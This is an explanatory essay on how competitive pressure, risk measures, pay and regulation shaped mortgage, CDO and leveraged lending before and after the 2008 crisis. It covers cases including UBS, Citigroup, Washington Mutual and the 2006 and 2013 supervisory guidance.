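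Denial rates can fall simply because better borrowers apply. To account for this, the economists estimated how applicants' characteristics, such as income and loan size, affected the chance of denial. They then checked whether lenders in an area denied fewer applicants than those characteristics would predict. They also examined separately how incumbents, the lenders already active in an area, behaved when large new lenders arrived.

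Incumbents lowered their standards when such lenders entered. Competitive pressure should produce this pattern, because the incumbents had been content with stricter terms until then. Standards also fell more in areas with larger credit booms, faster-rising house prices and more securitisation. The link with securitisation fits the idea that lenders took more risk when they could pass it on.

The result does not prove that entry caused the change. Large lenders may have chosen areas where standards were about to loosen anyway, because buyers were confident or house prices were rising. Some risky applicants may also have gone to the new lenders, leaving incumbents with fewer people to refuse. Federal records from that period did not include credit scores, so the economists could not fully rule this out.

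Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven also gave competition less prominence over time. In their 2008 paper they describe entry as "triggering" the decline in standards among incumbents, but in a 2009 draft they state only that entry contributed to it. In the version published in a journal in 2012, they emphasise demand, reporting that lenders refused fewer applicants and gave less weight to loan-to-income ratios where demand for credit grew faster. Competition therefore plausibly contributed to the general decline in standards, but growing demand could have caused much of it even if no lender was responding to its rivals.

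### Whether the firms wanted the risk

The competitive explanation would be weaker if these companies had wanted riskier loans regardless of what rivals did. Pay-option loans were very profitable, and some lenders had to create demand for them rather than meet demand they would otherwise have lost to competitors. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank that competed with Countrywide, studied how to sell more of what it called "our most profitable mortgage loan". It learned that few customers asked for the loan and that many of its own brokers thought it was bad for customers, so it had to persuade both groups.

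New Century is an even clearer case. Its quality-assurance staff found severe errors in its loans, and the company dissolved the department. Its internal auditors rated the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews, and the head of its lending subsidiary cut the auditors' budget. The examiner who investigated its bankruptcy described a "brazen obsession" with making more loans. Fear of rivals may have contributed, but the desire for growth is enough to explain what New Century did.

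Countrywide's lending was only partly defensive adoption. The company was trying to take business from others, with a target of 30 percent of the market. But it did so by copying whatever competitors offered, and its chief executive wanted to get rid of some of the resulting loans. The record suggests that Countrywide wanted market share and accepted the risk that came with it. Because Countrywide was so large, its loose terms then put pressure on others, including Fannie Mae.

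Fannie's motives changed between 2005 and 2007. In 2005 its executives said they feared losing customers, and the risks they listed were reasons to hold back. Levin told the inquiry that they had been "concerned about losing relevance in the marketplace", as Courthouse News reported. The Commission concluded that Fannie and Freddie had followed Wall Street into risky mortgages rather than leading it there, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. But by the spring of 2007 house prices were falling and the private-label market was in trouble. A company that had taken risks only to keep up with its rivals could have eased off then. Lund instead told the board that the disruption was a chance to win back market share, and Fannie's plan that June called for "moving deeper into the credit pool".

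Wells Fargo shows that a large lender could refuse at least one of these products. It made many other high-risk mortgages but decided against pay-option loans, which Countrywide and Washington Mutual sold aggressively. Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, told the inquiry that the decision had been hard at the time and that "we did lose revenue, and we did lose volume". The bank still remained one of the largest mortgage lenders in the country.

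## Banks that tried to catch up in mortgage securities: UBS and Citigroup

Wall Street banks packaged many of the loans from Countrywide and its competitors into securities. UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, and Citigroup, then the largest in the United States, both trailed their main rivals in parts of this business and tried to catch up. By the middle of 2008, UBS had written down its holdings (reduced their value in its accounts) by $42.8 billion. Citigroup wrote off about $30 billion on CDOs alone. At both banks, much of the losses came from securities that their staff had considered almost free of risk.

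### How a CDO works

Banks could easily sell the top layers of a mortgage security but had more trouble selling the lower layers, many of them rated BBB. CDOs provided a buyer. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, bankers pooled BBB layers from many mortgage securities and divided the pool into new layers. Rating agencies gave most of the new layers their highest grade, triple-A, reasoning that if one mortgage security went bad, another was unlikely to go bad at the same time.

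Suppose that the BBB layer of each mortgage pool absorbs any losses between 3 and 6 percent of the pool. A CDO holds $1 billion of these layers, in equal amounts from 100 pools. Its own bottom layers can absorb the first $400 million of losses, and the remaining $600 million is the top layer, which bankers called "super-senior" because it ranked above even the ordinary triple-A layers. If ten pools do very badly and the rest do well, the CDO loses at most $100 million and the super-senior layer loses nothing. The result is different if all the pools do somewhat badly together:

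| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss on the CDO's $1 billion | Loss on the super-senior layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | none | none |
| 4 percent | $333 million | none |
| 5 percent | $667 million | $267 million (44 percent) |
| 6 percent | $1 billion | $600 million (100 percent) |

The super-senior layer is safe if the mortgage pools each lose 4 percent and worthless if they each lose 6 percent. Its safety therefore depends almost entirely on the pools not failing together. When house prices fell across the country, the pools did fail together.

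### Why banks kept the top layer

Hedge funds often bought the bottom layer of a CDO, which paid the most, and other CDOs bought most of the middle layers. The super-senior layer paid so little that few investors wanted it. For a time the insurer AIG took on much of its risk by selling credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller receives a regular fee and promises to cover losses on a security. When AIG began pulling back in 2006, banks kept more of the risk.

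A bank that couldn't sell the top, or "super-senior", layer had to keep it or give up the deal and its fees. Capital rules made it cheap to keep. Banks must fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, but according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*, Citigroup judged that the super-senior layers it held for trading required practically none. Citigroup also valued these layers at more than anyone would pay for them. Richard Bookstaber, a former head of risk management at Citigroup, called this "a hidden subsidy of the CDO business", because the arranging desk could report a profit on deals that would have lost money if it had sold every layer.

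Because the super-senior layers paid little, a bank had to hold a lot of them to earn much. A bank that earned 0.2 percentage points more on them than it paid to borrow would make $100 million a year on $50 billion of holdings. A 1 percent fall in their value would cost it $500 million, or five years of that income.

### UBS's plan to close the gap

In 2005 UBS's investment bank hired consultants to compare its fixed income business, which traded bonds and similar securities, with those of its competitors. According to UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders, quoted in the blog The Recapitulator (2008), the consultants found that the investment bank lagged furthest behind in fixed income, where its position had been slipping since 2002. They named mortgage securities as a significant opportunity for growth and recommended investing in several areas, including subprime and adjustable-rate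 mortgage products, but they did not consider how much risk UBS could bear.

They also set a demanding benchmark, comparing UBS in each product with the top three banks for that product, which could differ from one product to the next. A bank could fall short of this standard in almost every product and still be as strong overall as any single competitor. UBS was measuring itself against the best results of any bank, much as Countrywide had matched the loosest terms offered by any lender.

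UBS's board set the investment bank ambitious targets for profit and for its standing against direct competitors, but kept a conservative risk appetite. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of an investigation by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank regulator, concludes that the targets conflicted with the risk appetite. Some UBS staff told investigators they had felt this conflict in high-yield products and in lending for company buyouts. Others thought the existing limits left enough room for profitable growth, and their view prevailed at the time. Super-senior CDOs must have seemed to resolve the conflict, since they let the business grow while using very little of its risk limits.

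UBS was also short of experienced people. In 2005 it had set up an in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, which drew more than 100 senior staff away from the investment bank, almost all from fixed income. The investment bank was therefore trying to rebuild skills while it expanded. To win fees for arranging CDOs, it bought mortgage securities and held them until it had enough for a new deal, a stage known as the warehouse. Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008) reported that UBS set no overall limit on the face value of the CDO warehouse in 2006 or 2007.

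By the third quarter of 2006, some of UBS's competitors had begun to reduce their securitisation business and their exposure to US housing. A bank that was only imitating its rivals might have done the same. UBS's fixed income managers saw that the housing market was weakening, but they believed that their own strategies carried little risk. In an internal paper at the end of May 2007, they forecast considerable growth in securitisation, which would require much higher risk limits. According to the bank's report to shareholders, the CDO desk asked for higher limits that spring, disregarding its own analysis of the market. The Swiss regulator found only that managers had considered making such a request.

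UBS's super-senior holdings grew in the first half of 2007 and reached $50 billion. Salmon pointed out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* that UBS had bought $20.8 billion of them from others. UBS didn't need those purchases to finish its own deals and collect the fees, which suggests that it wanted the securities as an investment. It eventually wrote down its super-seniors by about $21.7 billion. Most of its other losses came from Dillon Read and from the unit that managed the bank's spare cash, which had invested in triple-A securities backed by mortgages and other consumer debts.

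### Limits that did not register the risk

UBS controlled its trading risk mainly through *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a position could lose over a short period in all but the worst few cases. A 99 percent one-day value at risk of $10 million, for example, means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. The estimate depends on past prices, and UBS used five years of data from a period of relatively steady growth, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk. Triple-A securities had barely moved in price during those years, so the bank's models showed almost no risk in holding them.

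Hedging made the positions even harder to see. UBS bought protection against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on some of its super-seniors and then treated them as fully hedged. On a $1 billion holding, this protection covered at most $40 million, but a 44 percent loss, as in the example above, would be $440 million. Risk reports to senior management left out positions that the bank considered hedged, so UBS could add such positions without raising the reported total. For other super-seniors, UBS bought full protection from specialist bond insurers, but it did not account for the fact that a fall in CDO prices would probably weaken those insurers too.

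Most of the business lines had no ceiling on face value, which would have worked even if the models were wrong. In March 2007 a senior risk committee turned down a proposal for firm limits on the size of the balance sheet, at least for the time being. UBS had an approval process for the partly hedged deals, but it began only after the bank held the securities, which made refusal difficult.

UBS's risk controls did little to stop the build-up. According to Lanka Business Online, UBS acknowledged that its market risk staff had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as its subprime holdings grew. The Swiss regulator found that the trading desks pressed these staff for quick, favourable decisions, and that the staff tended to keep their checks as quick and limited as possible. Internal auditors repeatedly criticised the investment bank's computer systems and approval procedures but did not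 warn about subprime securities. UBS's research analysts had published a good deal about the worsening mortgage market, including an investor presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect triple-A securities to suffer.

### Rivalry, risk measures and pay at UBS

UBS's investigators and the Swiss regulator both listed competition among the causes of the losses. The regulator wrote that pressure to reverse the bank's decline against its competitors had "created a climate that paved the way" for later mistakes. UBS found no fundamental flaw in its objectives, but it accepted that how it carried out its growth plans, and senior managers' failure to question them, had contributed. Competition helps explain why UBS expanded in mortgage securities in 2005 and 2006, but not why the bank thought $50 billion of them was safe.

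UBS's regulator concluded that the bank did not know the extent or nature of its subprime exposure until August 2007, and named poor risk assessment by both traders and risk staff as one of the main causes. Internal reports to senior management remained optimistic until mid-2007. UBS did not clearly show any of the three signs of a firm exceeding its risk tolerance. These positions hardly affected the measures used to set its limits, the risk function did not object, and nobody is on record as calling the risk too high.

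Pay had a less direct influence. UBS admitted that it had rewarded short-term profit and given employees too little reason to protect the bank in the long run. It also lent to all its trading businesses at the same low rate, based on the whole bank's strong credit rating. A desk could borrow at that rate, buy super-seniors that paid slightly more, and immediately record the difference as profit. The regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn a higher bonus, but bonuses can still make a trade attractive to people who sincerely believe it is safe.

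These conclusions have limits. UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the bank's report with help from two law firms and an accounting firm, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. A bank facing angry shareholders has reason to prefer to explain its losses as honest mistakes. The regulator had supervised UBS throughout the boom and conceded that supervisors had also missed the danger. UBS did not try to weigh the causes against each other, so the share of the $42.8 billion due to competition is unknown.

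UBS repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests for higher limits and for approval of particular buyout loans, even though competitors were lending heavily. After large losses on commercial mortgages in Switzerland in the 1990s, the bank disliked loans that it might not be able to sell, and preferred securities that seemed easy to trade. It therefore held back from buyout lending, where it recognised the risk, and expanded in mortgage securities, where its measures concealed the risk. Competition drew UBS into that market, but the scale of its expansion seems to have resulted from misjudging the risk.

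### Citigroup and the dancing remark

Charles Prince's comment about dancing, the best-known statement of competitive pressure from the period, was about buyout loans. In a buyout, a private equity firm buys a company largely with borrowed money. A bank arranged the loan and then sold most of it to other lenders and investors, who by 2007 were accepting very loose terms. Some loans let the borrower pay interest by taking on more debt, and others dropped the usual conditions, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash. The bank risked promising a loan and then finding no buyers for it.

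Prince knew about this danger. In July 2007, he said that when the music stopped "in terms of liquidity", meaning when buyers for the loans disappeared, things would be "complicated". Until then, he said, "you've got to get up and dance", and Citigroup was "still dancing". Within weeks, the market for these loans seized up, and banks had to keep many they had planned to sell.

Prince made the remark before the losses, so it is useful evidence that he expected the boom to end badly for somebody and saw no way for Citigroup to stop early. But it does not show that he thought the bank was exceeding its risk tolerance. According to minutes of a 2007 meeting of senior supervisors, which are among the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's hearing documents, Citigroup's senior management, business staff and risk managers did not fully appreciate the market risk of its buyout loans. Prince may have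 foreseen the kind of trouble coming without realising how large it would be.

Charles Prince, Citigroup's former chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that private equity firms had been driving hard bargains and that it was "not credible for one institution to unilaterally back away" from buyout lending. He said he had therefore suggested that regulators tighten standards for all the banks at once. At the April hearing, he compared a securities firm to a baseball team whose players have no contracts and can join another team on any day. According to the NZ Herald, he said a bank could not tell its bankers to sit out a business for a year "until things become more rational" and still expect to have anyone left.

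The argument about staff adds another risk of waiting to the two-firm race described earlier. If a firm that waits loses its specialists as well as some business, it can't easily return when conditions improve, so even a short wait may do lasting damage. UBS's experience gives this some support, since its investment bank lost senior staff to UBS's own hedge fund, which left it weaker at the work it was trying to expand.

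Still, Prince gave this testimony after the losses, to explain decisions that were part of the reason he lost his job. Bill Thomas, the inquiry's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) accepted the general point about competition but asked for evidence that he had really urged regulators to step in. Such evidence would make his account much stronger, because it would show that he wanted a common limit before he needed an excuse. Without it, the testimony is best read as evidence of how he understood his choices, and it provides little evidence of what would have happened if Citigroup had withdrawn.

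### Citigroup's CDO losses

Prince's argument also applies to only part of Citigroup's trouble. The bank did use its size to catch up in CDOs, rising from fourteenth to second among the firms that arranged them. But Prince told the inquiry that he had not known about the super-senior layers, not that competition had forced him to accept their risk. According to HousingWire, he said that $40 billion of top-rated, "zero risk paper" on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention".

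Some of these holdings began as guarantees called liquidity puts. Citigroup had helped CDOs raise money by selling short-term debt, and it guaranteed to buy the debt back if investors no longer wanted it. This kept the top layers off its books until investors stopped buying. After the bank's treasury department stopped new guarantees, the CDO desk kept super-senior layers directly. In October 2007 Citigroup publicly reported $13 billion of subprime exposure, while an internal review put the figure at $55 billion. In written questions to Prince, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that the larger figure also included $16 billion of super-senior debt and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar commitments. Prince resigned in November, the day Citigroup announced write-downs of $8 billion to $11 billion, according to Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent*.

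Citigroup's risk function was weaker than its formal structure suggested. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said that almost the first thing he did as chief executive in 2003 was to take the risk staff out of the business units. The chief risk officer then reported directly to him, and the risk staff's pay no longer depended on the profits of the units they checked. Yet the inquiry found that risk managers had granted exceptions to limits and also raised the limits, although they had told regulators they would restrain the business. Citigroup came closer than UBS to exceeding its risk tolerance, but most of those involved still seem to have thought the top layers were safe.

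Pay at Citigroup also encouraged the build-up. Traders received credit at bonus time for the interest earned by securities in the CDO warehouse, while the bank would bear any loss on them. Citigroup had a policy for reclaiming pay in narrow circumstances, but never used it to recover any after the CDO losses.

### Firms that stayed out or cut back

Toronto-Dominion, one of Canada's largest banks, decided in 2005 to leave structured products, the business that included CDOs. Its exit tests Prince's claim that no bank could withdraw alone, which implies that a bank that tried would suffer badly. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, later explained that he did not want the bank to do things he could not understand. The bank took losses that year as it closed its positions, and it gave up a business in which competitors went on making money for about two more years. It could bear this because it earned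 most of its profit from ordinary retail banking, in a Canadian market that a few large banks dominated. It did not need structured products to keep its depositors or borrowers.

JPMorgan, a direct competitor of Citigroup, fits Prince's argument less easily. Its bankers had pioneered some of the techniques behind CDOs in the 1990s. In *Fool's Gold* (2009), the journalist Gillian Tett describes how they studied mortgage CDOs and could not see how these would make money after the cost of insuring or holding the super-senior layer. JPMorgan largely held back, and in late 2006 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told staff to reduce the bank's subprime holdings. The bank gave up fees that rivals were collecting, but its large credit card, branch banking and payments businesses supported its earnings. It also held back because it had estimated the risk better than UBS had, which made waiting look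 less costly.

JPMorgan did lend heavily for buyouts and had to write down some of those loans in 2007, which fits Prince's claim that it was difficult to leave that business. UBS repeatedly refused buyout deals, which counts against the claim, although it stayed in the market. Neither bank closed the business for a year, so what would have happened to its staff is unknown.

Firms without a large retail bank behind them also withdrew. PIMCO, a large investment company that managed CDOs, stopped taking on new ones because the quality of mortgage securities was falling. Scott Simon, a managing director, told an industry conference that PIMCO would not damage its reputation for fees. An executive at Maxim Group, a competing CDO manager, called that kind of explanation "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later failed to make interest payments, and the rating agencies cut the other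 six to junk status.

At AIG, a few executives concluded that the company was not earning enough for the subprime risk it insured, and in early 2006 they persuaded their superiors to stop insuring it. One of them, Gene Park, recalled an investment banker at another firm telling him that others would take AIG's place. AIG still completed deals already under way and kept the contracts it had written, so the decision came too late to protect it. The banks found other ways to carry on, including keeping more of the top layers themselves. A firm that left early enough could limit its own losses, but its departure did not make the others stop.

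These examples may make abstaining look too attractive. People remember Toronto-Dominion and JPMorgan because they turned out to be right, and a bank that left a profitable market too soon, in 2002 for example, would have attracted little notice. The two banks do show that large firms with other sources of income could withdraw, but a specialist that depended on mortgage fees might have had to close.

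### Chief executives' own shareholdings

A simple explanation for the crisis is that bank executives gambled because they kept the gains and left the losses to others. If so, banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth in the company's shares should have been more careful and lost less. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) by comparing chief executives' incentives at nearly 100 US banks in 2006 with how the banks performed during the crisis.

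"Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" found no evidence that banks did better during the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in stock options, or a larger share in cash bonuses, did not do worse than others. In the median case, a chief executive's shares and options in the bank were worth more than eight times his or her annual pay. The chief executives did not sell shares ahead of the crisis and suffered very large losses when prices fell.

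This is hard to reconcile with the idea that chief executives knew a collapse was coming and expected to escape it. It is more consistent with misjudgment, and with Prince's statement that $40 billion of super-seniors would not have worried him. It also counts against the prediction that managers with more of their own money at stake are less likely to take dangerous risks because others are taking them.

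The study does not rule out other explanations based on incentives. It covers chief executives, but the people who built up the CDO positions at UBS and Citigroup worked several levels below them and received bonuses based on each year's profits. A large shareholding does not necessarily make an executive cautious, because shareholders can gain from risks whose worst losses fall on creditors or taxpayers. An executive may also have earned enough in the good years to stay rich after the shares collapsed. Pay that depends on beating competitors, the mechanism Rajan described, can push a manager to follow them whether or not the manager owns many shares.

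## What happened when supervisors set common lending limits

Charles Prince said that no bank could stop making buyout loans on its own, and that he had therefore suggested that regulators restrain all the banks at once. US regulators tried something similar twice. They set common standards in 2006 for riskier kinds of home loans, and in 2013 for loans to companies already deep in debt, including buyout loans.

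The two-firm race described earlier shows why such a limit has to apply to both firms. Moving early in that race corresponds to making risky loans. If both firms face a penalty of 2.5 for moving early, it outweighs the gain of 2, so both wait. If only one faces the penalty, its rival still moves early. The firm facing the penalty then earns 5 by waiting and 4.5 by moving early, so it waits, while its rival earns 12. Without any limit, both would have moved early and earned 7 each.

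The penalty also deters firms only if they expect to pay it. With a penalty of 2.5, if regulators catch fewer than four in five early movers, the expected penalty is below 2 and both firms go ahead. A firm that has already moved is harder to deter because it may have to abandon systems and dismiss staff to go back. If going back costs 1, a penalty of 2.5 is no longer enough to make the firm do so.

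### The 2006 mortgage guidance

Federal regulators noticed in 2004 that mortgage products were changing, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The next year, examiners studied six companies that together made almost half of US home loans. Sabeth Siddique, then head of credit risk in the Federal Reserve's supervision division, said they found "a very rapid increase in the volume of these irresponsible loans". The agencies responded with nonbinding guidance. Susan Bies, then a Fed governor, recalled that some colleagues thought this would be enough for banks to "get the message".

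Five agencies published a draft, *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Products* (2005), in the Federal Register that December. They published the final text there the following autumn as *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risks* (2006). It covered home loans that let borrowers put off repaying principal or interest, chiefly interest-only and pay-option loans.

The most important standard covered how lenders judged whether a borrower could afford a loan. They were to use the full interest rate that applied after any teaser period, assume the borrower would repay the whole debt by the end of the term, and include any amount by which the debt could grow. On the $400,000 pay-option loan described earlier, the minimum payment was $1,300 a month, but the debt could grow to $460,000. Repaying that over thirty years at 7 percent takes about $3,060 a month. To keep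 payments below a third of income, a lender would therefore need a borrower earning about $110,000 a year, rather than the roughly $47,000 needed to cover the minimum payment alone.

The agencies also warned lenders against loans that borrowers could repay only by selling or refinancing the home, and told them to verify income more carefully as other risks increased. But they banned none of these practices and set no ceiling on the share of such loans a bank could hold. They wrote that prudent lending depended on a bank's "internal discipline" to keep its standards "despite competitive pressures", though a bank with enough discipline to ignore its competitors would have had little need of a common standard.

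The agencies received about 100 letters on the draft. Most of the banks and industry groups that wrote thought it too prescriptive, and some said it would stifle innovation and keep qualified borrowers from getting loans. Many opposed the assumption that borrowers would make only the minimum payment, which they considered a worst case. A smaller group, including several community bankers, wanted tougher limits. The agencies kept the affordability standard. They also refused to exempt loans with long interest-only periods, partly because lenders might redesign products to qualify.

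### Lenders outside the guidance

Many lenders also objected that the guidance would put them at a disadvantage because it did not apply to all their competitors. It covered banks, savings banks and credit unions with federally insured deposits, along with their affiliates. Independent mortgage companies such as New Century answered to state regulators. Bies told the inquiry that the Fed had worried about this too. Two associations of state regulators agreed to prepare a parallel version, but each state would decide whether to apply it.

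The guidance also left out loans whose payments covered both interest and principal from the start, which included many subprime loans with teaser rates. The agencies did not issue a separate statement on subprime loans until mid-2007, when much of that market was already collapsing.

Opposition from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks, helped delay the guidance for almost a year, giving lenders more time to build their businesses around nontraditional mortgages. In September 2005 an OTS official had predicted that persuasion and press attention would "have already done the trick" before any guidance came out, according to an exhibit list in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). But Inside Mortgage Finance's *Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgages Could Heighten Repurchase Risks for Loan Sellers*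 (2006) reported that by October 2006 these loans made up more than half of the collateral for new private-label mortgage securities.

### Why Washington Mutual held off

Washington Mutual was the largest savings bank under the OTS, and the guidance applied to it. On October 12, 2006, the bank's staff met OTS officials to discuss the guidance. According to the bank's notes, the officials called it "flexible" and pointed out that most of it used "should" rather than "must". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' later report, also titled *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes what followed.

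Washington Mutual calculated that the new affordability standard could cut its pay-option lending by 33 percent. In March 2007 Ron Cathcart, the executive in charge of risk, recommended "holding off on implementation" until the bank had no choice. He said it might have to act if its regulator applied pressure or if an unexpected announcement by Countrywide made delay look bad. The bank had already been making pay-option loans under its old standards for months. At the end of January it held $62 billion of these loans, and the debt was growing on 80 percent of them.

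Cathcart's advice closely matches the choice in the two-firm race. A bank that complied alone would lose business, but its calculation would change if its main rival complied too or its regulator insisted. The advice is more striking because it came from the bank's head of risk. But Washington Mutual also considered the pay-option loan its most profitable mortgage, so it might have delayed even without a rival. The memo shows that the bank considered Countrywide's actions in deciding when to comply, but not how much it feared losing customers.

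Weak enforcement, not gaps in coverage, was the larger reason for Washington Mutual's delay, since the guidance also covered Countrywide. An OTS review found that the bank was not following the guidance but recommended no action to make it comply. In April 2007 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits, asked to inspect its loan files for compliance. The OTS refused and disclosed that it was giving savings banks more time. According to a statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the OTS still recorded Washington Mutual as out of compliance in 2008, the year the bank failed.

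Regulators also had competitive reasons to be lenient, because lenders could choose their regulator by changing their charter and regulators depended on fees from the firms they supervised. Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's budget from 2005 to 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Countrywide moved to the OTS in March 2007. Its chief executive had written that the Fed was "now troubled by pay options while the OTS is not", though the company said publicly that it wanted a single regulator focused on housing. After Washington Mutual failed, its lead OTS examiner recalled the refrain that "our shops have to make these loans in order to be competitive", an argument that makes a common standard hard to maintain if the people enforcing it accept it.

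Other federal regulators, however, required prompt compliance, and most Massachusetts lenders generally supported the guidance, according to Banker & Tradesman's *New Guidance Addresses Exotic Mortgage Risks*. But the guidance's effect on the whole market is almost impossible to measure, because pay-option lending would have fallen sharply even if regulators had done nothing. House prices were already weakening when the guidance came out, and within a year investors had largely stopped buying private-label mortgage securities.

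### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

Leveraged loans are loans to companies that already have heavy debts. *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, by Kim, Plosser and Santos (2016) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes why regulators became concerned about these loans again after the crisis. Lending was growing fast, unregulated investors were playing a larger part, and underwriting standards were slipping, much as in the mortgage market before 2007.

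In March 2013 the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance that, unlike the mortgage guidance, included a numerical benchmark. The agencies said that debt of more than six times a company's annual EBITDA would raise concerns in most industries. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of the cash a business generates. The agencies also treated a company's ability to pay off all its senior secured debt, or half its total debt, within five to seven years as evidence of adequate repayment capacity.

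Suppose that a company earns $100 million a year by this measure and owes $700 million. Its debt is seven times its earnings, above the benchmark. At a rate of 7 percent, it pays $49 million in interest in the first year. Repaying half of the debt over seven years takes another $50 million a year, so the company would have $1 million left that year for taxes and new equipment.

Banks changed little at first. The benchmark was not a ban, and a bank that turned down a deal at seven times earnings could not be sure that its competitors would do the same. On November 7, 2014, the agencies published answers to banks' questions about how they would apply the guidance, along with the results of a joint examination that had found serious weaknesses in how banks made and managed leveraged loans.

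*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the original guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the later clarification. By then, the benchmark had been public for more than a year and a half. Banks therefore seem to have responded once they understood what examiners would object to and expected them to check. The clarification and the examination results came out together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

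The banks' response supports Prince's argument. Large banks that competed for the same deals cut back during the same period, which they had not done when each set its own limits. This is stronger evidence than his testimony because it shows what banks did when a common limit took effect, rather than how an executive explained past decisions. But the limit did not apply to lenders outside the banking system.

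### Where the lending went

Nonbanks, such as investment firms and finance companies that do not take deposits, increased their leveraged lending as banks cut theirs. Nonbank lending nearly doubled from its pre-guidance level, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance*, which summarises the New York Fed research. Nonbanks made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests they lacked the capacity to replace banks on the biggest deals.

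Total lending can still fall when nonbanks nearly double their lending, if they start from a small base. For example, suppose banks lend $90 billion and nonbanks lend $10 billion. If banks then cut their lending by 20 percent and nonbanks double theirs, banks lend $18 billion less and nonbanks lend $10 billion more. Total lending falls by $8 billion, and the nonbanks' share rises from 10 percent to about 22 percent. A limit that covers only some lenders can therefore reduce total risky lending and also move some of it to lenders outside the limit.

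The banks under the closest supervision retreated after the clarification, which suggests that the guidance caused part of the shift. Nonbanks may also have grown for other reasons, including investors' search for higher returns while interest rates were low. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, so the loans that moved were not necessarily worse than before, but supervisors had less power over them.

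Banks may have kept some of the risk indirectly. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending, though they could have used the money for other purposes. An earlier working-paper version of *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but that it was less clear whether the guidance had made the financial system safer.

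How much risk returns to a bank depends on how the nonbank funds its loans. If a bank lends $100 million directly to an indebted company and 40 percent is never repaid, the bank loses $40 million. If a nonbank makes the same loan with $30 million of its own money and $70 million borrowed from the bank, the nonbank absorbs the first $30 million of losses and the bank loses only $10 million. The bank is safer, but the company is as deeply in debt as before. The bank's examiners may see only a loan to a finance company. Several banks that lend to the same nonbank could also all lose money at once if it fails.

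The failure of Tricolor, a nonbank that sold used cars and lent money to the buyers, showed that such losses can reach banks. JPMorgan, Fifth Third and Barclays had given Tricolor credit lines before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, according to a letter to regulators released by the Senate Banking Committee. The comparison is imperfect because Tricolor made subprime car loans rather than leveraged loans to companies, and because fraud allegedly caused its collapse. The alleged fraud may have included pledging the same loans to several lenders.

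Once risk moved to nonbanks, it was also harder to say who should deal with it. When leveraged lending again caused concern in about 2019, it was unclear which agency would be responsible for responding, according to American Banker's *6 policy responses to leveraged lending fears*. The head of the OCC had said the year before that banks "really kind of stayed on the rails". That was a reasonable defence of the banks, but he had no comparable authority over the nonbanks that had replaced them.

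### Withdrawal of the guidance

The 2013 leveraged lending guidance had a weak legal basis. Under the Congressional Review Act, federal agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, determined that the guidance counted as a rule under that law, but the agencies had never submitted it.

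In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee urged regulators to withdraw the guidance. They wrote that it had made bank credit harder to get and was an ineffective way to manage the risks of truly high leverage, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). They also complained that examiners had kept enforcing it after the 2017 finding. Banks had long argued that the policy put them at a disadvantage to nonbank competitors, according to Hill's *OCC, FDIC Scrap Obama-Era Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2025).

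The OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance and the 2014 clarification on December 5. They said the guidance was too restrictive and so broad that it covered some loans to financially strong companies. They also said it had caused banks to lose significant market share to nonbanks and had pushed lending beyond regulators' reach. The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal and, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, had not yet acted on its own.

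The OCC and FDIC replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Each bank should have a clear risk appetite, analyse borrowers' finances, monitor loans throughout their lives, and decide for itself what counts as a leveraged loan. These principles are sensible for a single bank, but they set no common benchmark. If one bank caps borrowers' debt at six times earnings and another at seven, the more cautious bank can again lose deals by keeping to its limit. Examiners can still object to unsafe lending, but they will find it harder to compare banks that use different definitions.

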